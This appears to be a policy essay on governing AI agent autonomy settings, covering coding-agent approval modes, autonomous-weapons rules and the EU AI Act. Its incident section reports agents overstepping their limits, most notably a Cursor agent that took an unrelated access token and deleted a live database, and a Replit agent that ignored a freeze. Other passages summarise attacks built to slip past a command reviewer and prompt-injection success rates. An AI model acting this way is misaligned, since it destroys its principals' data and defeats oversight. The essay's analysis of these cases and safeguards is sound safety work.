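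Reviewers can improve when someone attacks them systematically. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had worked. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

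Some dangers don't appear in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that Claude Code's auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a requested database update also dropped three tables. The user had asked for each command, so a person reading the prompt would probably have approved it too. The paper's alternative is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of its effects. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the update.

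### Bypass mode has no reviewer

None of this supports turning off approval altogether. If Claude Code had been in bypass mode during the tester experiment, nearly all 1,053 commands would presumably have run, 16% more than the 910 that people let through and about nine times the 116 that the reviewer let through. Users as inattentive as the testers would therefore lose only a little protection by switching from manual approval to bypass mode, but most of it by switching from auto mode.

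*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. These are counts of reported incidents, not rates, so they can't show which setting is riskier.

How much a reviewer helps also depends on the model behind the agent. At Anthropic's request, the testing company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read, in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded under Full Access and 5.83% under automatic review. A reviewer could add little protection to Anthropic's latest models, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them in bypass mode. None succeeded in auto mode.

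The comparison between companies is less reliable than the comparison between settings. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and it did not test either company's own browser protections. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. An agent that resists planted instructions can still delete the wrong thing while trying to help, as happened in most of the incidents below.

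### Incidents traced to their settings

In each of these five cases, an agent destroyed data without any attacker.

| Incident | Setting at the time | Who chose it | Would a lower setting have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Able to change a live database, under a written freeze | Replit offered no planning-only mode | Probably, if one had existed |
| Claude Code on Mike Wolak's computer, October 2025 | Permission prompts on | The user kept them on | No, he approved the command |
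| Claude Code and Alexey Grigorev's course platform, February 2026 | Bypass mode | The user | Not at the last step, but perhaps earlier |
| Cursor at PocketOS, April 2026 | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursor, reported by a forum user, June 2026 | Automatic review | A pre-ticked box in Cursor | Probably |

A permission prompt might not have saved Grigorev's database. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he confirms that he had turned the prompts off by using bypass mode. But he also saw the agent propose the command that destroyed the database, and agreed to it. He didn't know that the agent had unpacked a file describing his live system into the working folder, so the command now applied to the real database. In the comments under his own account, a reader asked whether a check before deletion would have helped. The reply, evidently from Grigorev himself, was that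 the deletion would "most likely" still have happened.

An earlier prompt might have done more good. Terraform's record of the existing system was on Grigorev's old laptop, so it planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. By the time he noticed, the agent was already creating them, and cleaning up the duplicates led to the deletion. With prompts on, he could have checked why the number was so high before any duplicates were created. He has since turned on deletion protection and started exporting a separate backup every night, both of which work in any mode.

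Wolak lost more, even though he had approval prompts on. Docker reports that Claude Code ran a delete command from the root of his file system and removed every file he owned. The software hadn't detected how the command would expand before he approved it. More approval prompts wouldn't have prevented the loss, but a sandbox that limited writes to the project folder would have.

The Cursor user's case is the best evidence here for a lower setting. In the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the user says they always chose Allowlist, which asks before running commands they haven't approved in advance. At the end of June, commands started running without approval, and one deleted a database. The first reply explains that the approval card included a ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking Run without unticking it approved that command and also changed the mode for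 all later ones.

The user watched commands closely and would probably have had a chance to refuse the deletion. That depends on the user's own account, which doesn't give the command, and one post in the thread says the box doesn't appear at all. A later reply argues that automatic review is safer for most people on Allowlist, who click Run without thinking. Anthropic's data suggest this may well be true, but it doesn't justify moving careful people to a different mode without a clear choice, since they are the most likely to be worse off.

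At PocketOS, access mattered at least as much as any approval setting. Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a password problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. Crane doesn't state which mode Cursor was in, so outsiders can't tell whether a person had a chance to refuse the deletion.

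The token came from Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't realise it could also delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. A person deleting the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, while the agent's direct request took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and now applies the same delay to both methods. The delay would have limited the damage whether a person, a reviewer or nobody had approved the request.

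Jason Lemkin, a Replit user, had no lower autonomy setting to choose. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but only as an instruction to the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive later announced a "planning-only" mode and separate test and live databases. Either would probably have protected the data if the software had enforced it.

A mode meant to restrict an agent can also fail. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* includes a case from December 2025 in which Cursor's agent deleted about 70 files while in plan mode, which is meant to prevent it from acting. Adversa, which sells security software, estimates that disabled safeguards explain "maybe half" of its nine cases, but its own list shows them clearly off in only two. The other cases include badly expanded commands, excessive access and, as at Amazon with Kiro, an approval step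 that never applied. Nine well-publicised incidents aren't a representative sample, but they show that restoring approval prompts would have left many of the causes in place.

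## What existing rules attach to: the ability, the setting or the use

The Altius drone can reportedly carry out an attack by itself, but its operators approve each target. It would fall under a law covering any weapon able to attack alone, but not under one covering only attacks that nobody approved. Lawmakers could also regulate the modes a system ships with. Each choice leaves a gap that vendors have reasons to use.

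### Where a rule can take hold

A rule on ability applies to whatever a system could do at its highest setting. It covers dormant autonomy from the day of sale, and a regulator can enforce it by testing the product, without watching its users. But it puts the same burden on every deployer, whether a company approves every command in Claude Code or runs it in bypass mode. The rule also misses abilities that a deployer adds later, such as access to an administrator's password. And it gives vendors a reason to leave out the most autonomous function until the product has passed review, then add it in an update.

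A rule on modes applies if the product has a particular setting, such as one that removes human approval. Regulators can read about the setting in the manual, and the duty falls on the company that set the upper limit on autonomy. However, autonomy can increase without a change of mode, as when a Claude Code user saves a broad allow rule or an Aegis crew enters a new doctrine statement. A vendor could therefore avoid the rule by replacing the switch labelled "autonomous" with finer options that together have the same effect, or by keeping an approval step that lets an operator accept a hundred targets with one click.

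A rule on use applies to what the deployer does, so it puts the duty on whoever raised the setting and not on cautious deployers. But a regulator has to find out what the setting was, and usually starts looking only after something has gone wrong. Such a rule also gives vendors an incentive to sell systems with a very high maximum autonomy setting and a manual that tells customers not to use it.

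The US directive on autonomous weapons and the EU AI Act both rely heavily on *intended* use, which is not exactly a system's ability, its setting or its actual use. Intended use is a statement, made before a system enters service, about what people will later do with it. Officials can use this statement to sort products early without treating every capable one as dangerous, but they may misclassify a product if the statement is inaccurate.

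### Which US weapons need senior review

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It adds two senior reviews to the testing and legal checks that weapons already go through. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, when it is put into operational use. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends.

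The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop". The rules also don't limit research, experiments or prototypes, so a company can build as much autonomy as it likes before senior review begins.

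Whether a weapon needs the review depends on two overlapping definitions. An autonomous weapon is one that "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. The first definition depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what it is intended to do, so the same weapon can meet both. The Altius does if it can attack on its own and the military intends to keep the approval step. Just Security avoids the overlap by calling a weapon fully autonomous only if it is "able and authorized" to select targets. That may be how the Pentagon thinks, but the directive's definition doesn't require authorisation.

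The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they are "without any modes of operation" in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone has an approval mode and an autonomous mode, and the Army plans to use only the approval mode. On a strict reading, the drone still needs review because its designers built one of its modes to work autonomously. Another paragraph supports this reading by listing weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes" among those that need approval.

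On a looser reading, the drone is exempt because nobody intends to use the autonomous mode. The directive's flow chart supports this reading, since a weapon "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system" skips the review. The strict reading fits the text better, because the words about modes would otherwise add almost nothing, but an official in a hurry may well follow the chart.

Even under the strict reading, a weapon can be exempt if it has the software to select targets but no mode that lets an operator use it. Bode and Watts worried about such latent capability in loitering munitions. The exemption would last until someone made the function available, which would probably count as a modification.

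The Department of Defense doesn't define "intended" or specify whose intention counts. It calls for officials to document any finding that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor could compare that record with what soldiers later did. But the department's directive doesn't require anyone to publish the record, and the people who want the weapon have an interest in finding it exempt.

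The boundary also depends on what an operator has "selected". An operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. Selecting a model of tank isn't enough, so a drone sent to find and attack every tank of that model isn't semi-autonomous. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for each tank, an attack that began as semi-autonomous may have become autonomous without anyone changing a setting.

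### Raising the setting after approval

A weapon could be classed as semi-autonomous and have its setting raised later. The directive deals with this partly through its rules on modifications. A non-autonomous weapon that is modified to become autonomous needs both reviews unless another exemption applies. An already approved autonomous weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", so it could be hard to judge whether a series of small updates requires new reviews.

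Turning on a mode the weapon already has might not count as a modification, because the weapon itself stays the same. But a less noticed paragraph makes combatant commanders, the officers in charge of US operations in a region or field, responsible for ensuring that weapons are not "employed or modified" outside the exemptions without specific approval. "Employed" is broad enough to include a change of setting. So if the Altius had entered service as a semi-autonomous weapon and a US unit facing heavy jamming wanted to drop the approval step for attacks, its commander would normally need permission from the senior officials.

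The directive therefore applies to use as well as to intended modes. This makes a limit set by policy alone stronger than it may sound, at least formally, but the commander still has to know the setting and obey the rule. The officer whose order led Patriot to shoot down the F/A-18 in 2003 apparently wasn't aware of the setting. To prevent such confusion, the directive requires displays that clearly show the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

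Testing is less certain to cover a dormant mode. When software changes after a weapon's first operational tests, testers have to look for new "operating states", and the Pentagon's test director can order extra tests of each one. An autonomous mode added by an update should get this scrutiny, but one built in from the start isn't new, so a unit could select it for the first time without triggering more tests. The general testing rules should already have covered a built-in mode, but they don't expressly require tests of modes that nobody plans to use. The test director's office may also have less capacity to check, because the latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

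Horowitz regards the choice of setting as part of the human judgment the directive requires. His example is a Phalanx operator who switches the gun to automatic because there are too many threats for a person to handle. A commander has authorised the gun's use, and the operator has judged that automatic fire is needed, so people have exercised judgment even though nobody approves each shot.

This argument is persuasive for a gun that defends one ship for a few minutes against incoming missiles. It is less persuasive when the mode stays on for days or the weapon travels, because whoever turns it on knows much less about what the weapon will encounter. Horowitz partly accepts this limit. He expects autonomy to work best on "cleaner" battlefields and thinks an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission.

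### Defensive weapons, exclusions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The examples are illustrations, not official classifications, except that Horowitz confirms the exemption for Phalanx.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No mode in which it is intended to be autonomous | A heat-seeking missile |
| Defence of bases with people in them, or of crewed ships and vehicles | An operator supervises; targets are equipment; the attack is urgent or overwhelming | Phalanx in automatic mode |
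| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | An operator supervises; targets are equipment | A gun on a supply robot |
| Non-lethal weapon that uses no physical force | Targets are equipment | A device that stops engines with radio waves |

The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships and bases, it doesn't require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". The owners of a drone in enemy territory could describe almost any weapon it carries as defending it. Kallenborn imagines a robot dog carrying supplies, with an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them provided it didn't target people, although tanks usually have people inside.

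The revision also lets a defensive weapon be located away from the base it protects and supervised remotely over a network. Breaking Defense concludes that if the network failed, the weapon could still fire with nobody watching. However, the directive's glossary requires that the operator of an operator-supervised weapon be able to stop an engagement even when the system fails, and it defines failure to include jamming and poor communications. A weapon designed to keep firing after losing its link may therefore not qualify for the exemption.

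The directive does not cover some systems, including mines, cyber weapons and anything that isn't a weapon system. CAPTOR, the mine that could launch a torpedo by itself, would not need a senior review today, and neither would an AI agent that attacks computer networks, however independently it worked.

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews, but the separate requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. The Pentagon can therefore skip the senior reviews most easily when a commander most wants to raise a weapon's autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress now requires the department to notify it of any waiver and to report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

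The senior review may have had little direct effect in its first years. In 2019, seven years after the original directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet suggests either no weapon had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers. Horowitz suggests that many people in the Pentagon may have proposed none because they wrongly believed autonomous weapons were forbidden. Officials could also have classed weapons capable of autonomy as semi-autonomous based on their intended use. In January 2023, the Pentagon told campaigners that it couldn't comment on specific weapons.

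Critics and defenders of the directive want different things from it. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revised text an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Horowitz considers it a strong policy because it makes the military show that a weapon works and is lawful. A weapon could pass that test and still attack without anyone approving the target, which is what many campaigners object to.

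### The overdue revision and the Senate bill

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text is the latest version found. An unpublished revision could exist, but US law requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

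The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A new text might favour the same aims. A weapon with an operator on the loop could count as controllable. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without federal approval. A vendor's remote lock on a weapon's autonomy setting would probably conflict with this rule, though the department could still have its own lock.

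CSIS proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets" by itself, including software that directs other weapons. This rule is based on ability and would cover command programs that assign targets to a fleet of drones. But CSIS would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might bring in more programs than senior officials could review seriously. Changing the definition alone also wouldn't solve the problem of dormant autonomy. The current definition already uses the word "can", and weapons like the Altius may escape review because of the exemption for intended use, which would remain in place.

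The Senate Armed Services Committee added its own rules to its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The pending provisions would write the review process into law, so the Pentagon couldn't abolish it just by rewriting the directive. Weapons would need a way for operators to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

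Target records would help investigators settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 in Libya. A log of who changed a weapon's mode, and when, would be just as useful for enforcing the rule on commanders, but the Arms Control Association doesn't list such a log among the bill's requirements. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, so the committee isn't trying to discourage these weapons.

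### The definition in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Recent versions of the experts' draft text describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Like the US definition, this one uses the word "can", which suggests that a weapon's ability determines whether it is covered. On that reading, the Altius would be covered even if its operator approved every attack.

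A government that wanted to exclude the Altius could argue that a weapon belongs in the category only when it is working without an operator. The draft leaves this open to dispute because it describes what the weapon can do and what the person doesn't do in the same sentence. If ability is enough, the rules apply to a state from the day it buys highly autonomous weapons, even if it promises to keep the approval step on.

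The wording could still change. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed on 21 November to begin developing international rules. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments haven't decided whether they will be legally binding.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. For civilian systems, its strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, but not general software development. A coding agent in bypass mode therefore doesn't trigger the Act's human-oversight duties just because it acts without approval, even if it could delete a company's database.

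Under the Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use that the vendor specifies, including the conditions of use, in its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales statements. So a vendor can't easily write "a person must approve every rejection" in the manual while its sales staff promise hiring without recruiters. The US directive has no comparable rule about where to look for an intention.

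The vendor of a high-risk system also has to assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. A vendor that includes a switch to turn approval off will struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted a customer using it. Many Claude Code users, for example, turn off prompts. The vendor then has to reduce the risk, perhaps by removing the switch, restricting it to administrators or adding another safeguard for when approval is off.

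Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight must match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. With few exceptions, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A system with a supervisor who watches and can intervene might comply, if the vendor can show that this oversight works.

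Deployers must also follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system has become dangerous, they must suspend its use and tell the vendor.

A deployer also becomes the "provider" under the Act, with the vendor's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes an ordinary system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, or makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the vendor didn't foresee or plan it in its original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

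Most of this is not yet in force. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's bans, which include most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026, vendors have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

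### A hiring agent with the approval step switched off

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that reads job applications, scores the candidates and drafts rejection letters. A recruiter has to approve each rejection. The employer has 4,000 applications for one job, so an administrator turns on a setting that lets the agent send the letters itself. The model, the scoring and the candidates' data stay the same, but a person who scores badly now gets a rejection that no recruiter has seen.

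Under the AI Act, the agent is high-risk at either setting because it evaluates job candidates. Changing the setting affects who has broken the rules and who has to correct the breach. The table shows the main duties.

| Who, and under which law | Approval on | Approval off, as the instructions allow | Approval off, against the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, AI Act from December 2027 | Assess risks and likely misuse; design for oversight; document the system | The same, and show that oversight works without approval of each rejection | The same for the product it sold; possibly no longer the provider of this employer's version |
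| Employer, AI Act from December 2027 | Follow instructions; assign a trained overseer; monitor; keep logs; inform candidates | The same, but the overseer watches and intervenes | In breach of the instructions; possibly also owes the provider's duties |
| Employer, EU data protection law now | Make sure the recruiter really decides | Have a legal ground for automated decisions; offer human review where required | The same |

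If the instructions allow the agent to send rejections itself, the employer remains a deployer. The vendor planned for this setting and is responsible for its design. The vendor couldn't simply rely on the recruiter's approval in its assessment, because the product also works without that approval.

If the instructions require human approval, the employer has clearly broken its duty to follow them. It is less clear whether the employer has also become the provider. One can argue that it has, because the definition of intended purpose includes the conditions of use. Human approval was one of those conditions, and removing it undermines the oversight that the vendor's assessment relied on.

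The argument against treating the employer as the provider is that it changed nothing in the system. It used a switch that the vendor had built, and the Act already has a rule for deployers who ignore instructions. The vendor may even have listed this change of setting as foreseeable misuse. But predicting that a customer may misuse a product is different from planning for it to do so, and the words "foreseen or planned" don't make clear whether a prediction is enough. A court could reasonably decide either way. The case for provider status would be stronger if the employer had written its own software to get around the approval step.

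If the employer counts as a provider, it would have to assess the whole system, prepare technical documents and register it. It may be unable to do this without the vendor's help, but the Act generally requires the original vendor to cooperate. A vendor that offers the switch and forbids its use might shift much of the burden to its customer, although it would still have to explain how it dealt with that predictable misuse.

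The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the vendor sells the agent in early 2027 and the employer turns off approval in 2028, they could disagree about whether the new setting counts as a significant design change.

The employer already has duties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The automated decision would have to be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the candidate's explicit consent. If the employer relied on a contract or consent, it would have to let rejected candidates ask for a person to review the decision.

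This rule governs use, so the administrator's click triggers it. Clicking "approve" 4,000 times without reading wouldn't necessarily avoid it, because European data protection authorities expect human involvement to be meaningful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. The rule could therefore apply even with the approval step still on, if a recruiter almost always follows the agent's score.

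### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train the largest AI models, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. An employer that only uses a hiring agent has no duties under the law, whichever setting it picks, and neither does a programmer who turns on bypass mode.

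The law does take some account of how independently a model acts. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore has to consider what its model might do unsupervised. But none of the database deletions described earlier would come close to that threshold.

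SB 53 also requires developers to state a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. These statements may show what a vendor expects customers to do, but they don't oblige customers to comply. However, a large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If such a company let its own agents run without approval, it would be both vendor and deployer, so the setting that allowed this could become relevant to its legal duties.

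New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places duties similar to SB 53's on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Both laws are aimed at the companies that build the models, so the RAISE Act won't cover an employer that switches off human approval.

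A narrower law in New York City does reach that employer. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring. Under the city's rules, this includes relying on a score alone or giving it more weight than any other factor. The law may not apply if a recruiter treats the agent's score as one minor consideration among many. An employer that lets the agent reject people on the score alone must have an independent bias audit from within the past year and notify candidates before using the tool.

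## Ways to govern a setting that deployers control

A law can forbid deployers from raising an autonomy setting, but someone still has to prevent the change, notice it or limit how long it lasts. Each party can easily leave this to the others and blame them when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that makes a mistaken purchase from an airline. The deployer could have required approval, the user could have refused to let the agent buy anything, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent.

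Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule outpatient appointments. A clerk approves every booking, move and cancellation during the day. Patients also cancel in the evening, and many of those slots stay empty because no clerk is there to offer them to other patients. The hospital wants the agent to work without approval from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The agent could then fill those slots, but it could also move a scan that a surgeon needs before an operation.

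The hospital may not need an agent for this. For repetitive tasks, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with US and other partner agencies, recommends considering other solutions, which may carry less risk. A short program that offers each empty slot to the next person on the waiting list can't move anyone's scan. But the hospital may still want the agent, perhaps because it can match patients to the right clinic.

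### A ceiling locked by the vendor

A vendor can limit how much autonomy a deployer can switch on by leaving a mode out of the product or by requiring a key that the vendor holds to enable it. For example, a vendor of hospital scheduling software could let the agent fill empty slots without approval but require approval to cancel or move an existing appointment, which would give the hospital most of what it wants.

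The lock also restricts customers who could use a higher mode safely, such as a programmer whose agent works on a copy of a project inside a container. Some customers will get around it by writing a small program that answers "yes" to every approval request, and the log will then record those answers as human approvals. Limits on access are harder to evade. If the agent's account in the hospital's booking system can't cancel appointments, automatic approval won't let it cancel them.

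Military buyers are unlikely to accept a lock that a company controls, but a government can limit the autonomy it allows itself to use. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) cites a US policy that forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. At the other extreme, DiNapoli quotes a description of a weapon whose operator can choose to have a human in, on or out of the loop.

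### A second person's approval

A deployer can have the software hold any switch to a more autonomous mode until a second person, with a separate login, confirms it. These requests are much rarer than prompts to approve single actions, so the second person has more reason to read them. They may still read carelessly, since Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

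The benefit of requiring two people to approve a change depends on them judging it independently. If each would accept a bad change 30% of the time, both will accept it 9% of the time. If the second person just trusts the first, both will still accept it 30% of the time.

The second person needs something definite to check, and whether an action can be reversed is a good place to start. Zheng and colleagues' third allowed level accepts reversibility in place of approval. They count a coding agent's saved changes as reversible, but not commands to an industrial chemical process.

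A clerk can undo an overnight booking in the morning, but by then the agent has already texted the patient about it. The second person could therefore approve the overnight mode on condition that the agent holds its messages until a clerk has checked the list at 7 a.m. The hospital would lose the earliest slots, because patients would hear about them too late.

### Higher modes that expire

An expiry time returns the software to the lower mode unless someone renews the higher one. This addresses a common failure, in which people raise a setting for a good reason and never lower it. Patriot's automatic mode outlasted the emergency that justified it, and an allow rule in Claude Code can outlast the job someone saved it for. The Australian and US agencies include "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of access rights, among the risks of agents, according to TechNation, a healthcare technology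 magazine.

If the hospital turns on the overnight mode for a two-week staff shortage and then forgets about it, the agent could still be working without approval a year later. A 14-day limit would prevent this. The vendor also has to decide what the agent does if the limit expires mid-task. An agent that has cancelled one appointment but not yet booked its replacement should finish or reverse the change before it stops.

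Expiry fails as a safeguard when people renew a mode out of habit. It can also disable the mode when it is most needed, for example when an air defence crew faces an incoming missile. Such a crew needs a warning well before the mode expires and a quick way to renew it.

### Records of every change

A useful record shows who changed a setting, when, from what to what, and which version of the software was running. To make the record tamper-evident, the software can give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

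*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. A person with full control of the log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the software should regularly send the latest one to someone outside, such as an auditor.

This method reveals tampering with entries but can't recover a change nobody recorded. The log therefore has to cover mode changes as well as new allow rules, tools and passwords. In a weapon, it should also cover doctrine statements and launcher status. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners recommend that vendors keep security logs by default and at no extra charge, because customers may not realise the logs' value until after an incident.

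In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Gerald Mako describes the software for US combat drones that fly alongside crewed aircraft. He warns that rapid over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records current. A record that autonomous mode was on is of little use if nobody can tell what that mode did on that day.

### Testing at the highest available setting

An agent might have five modes, a sandbox and a network connection that can each be on or off, and ten optional tools. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 possible configurations, more than anyone can test. But if the highest setting permits everything that the lower ones permit, testers can start there and cover every action the agent may take without approval. They will also avoid judging an agent safe just because it stopped to wait for approval.

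The scheduling vendor could run the agent unattended on a copy of the hospital's calendar with invented patients. If the testers watch 300 changes and find no serious mistake, that statistically rules out only error rates above about 1%. At 60 changes a night, the hospital would make 21,900 a year, so a 1% error rate would mean 219 serious mistakes. To rule out more than about 11 a year, the testers would need to see around 6,000 changes without a serious mistake.

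A lower setting can be more dangerous than the highest one in some respects. With a broad allow rule, for example, Claude Code can check some commands less closely in Manual mode than in auto mode. People can also misunderstand a mode that divides the work between them and the machine, as happened with Patriot's launchers in 2003. Testers should therefore also test the intermediate settings that customers use most.

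### Reports of how people use the settings

Testing can't show which settings customers will choose. Anthropic argues that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release can't fully describe it. A vendor can provide the missing information by publishing how often customers use each mode, how often they step in and what goes wrong.

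Such a report can include figures like Anthropic's. In its sample of tool calls from other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into one session, and it can't see whether a customer's staff review the results later. If the scheduling vendor built its agent on Claude, the vendor would be better placed than Anthropic to report how many hospitals turn approval off.

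CISA and its partners also want software companies to publish aggregate data on access rights that customers grant but never use. For example, if almost no hospital's agent used its right to cancel appointments over a six-month period, the vendor could remove that right from the default with little inconvenience to hospitals. The main weakness of voluntary reports is that the company chooses what to count and when to publish it.

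### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. An outside body would issue it, possibly a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

The developer first gives the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the developer receives a certificate for that level. If it fails, the issuer asks for a revised agent, a revised case or both. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

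The certificate covers only the configuration the issuer tested, so a new tool or environment requires renewal, though the issuer could process minor changes quickly.

Feng and colleagues discuss changes that developers make, but not changes that customers make by flipping a switch. By day, the hospital's clerk is roughly an "approver", the user's role at their fourth level of autonomy. At night the agent has nobody to ask, which puts it at or near the fifth level. A vendor couldn't honestly claim that a product with an overnight switch stays at or below the fourth level, so it would have to certify the product at the fifth, lock the switch or obtain a certificate for each configuration.

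The certificate describes the agent as the vendor sold it, but the hospital could still change the settings without telling the issuer. As one safeguard, the hospital's booking system could compare the agent's current settings with the certificate and refuse the connection if they don't match.

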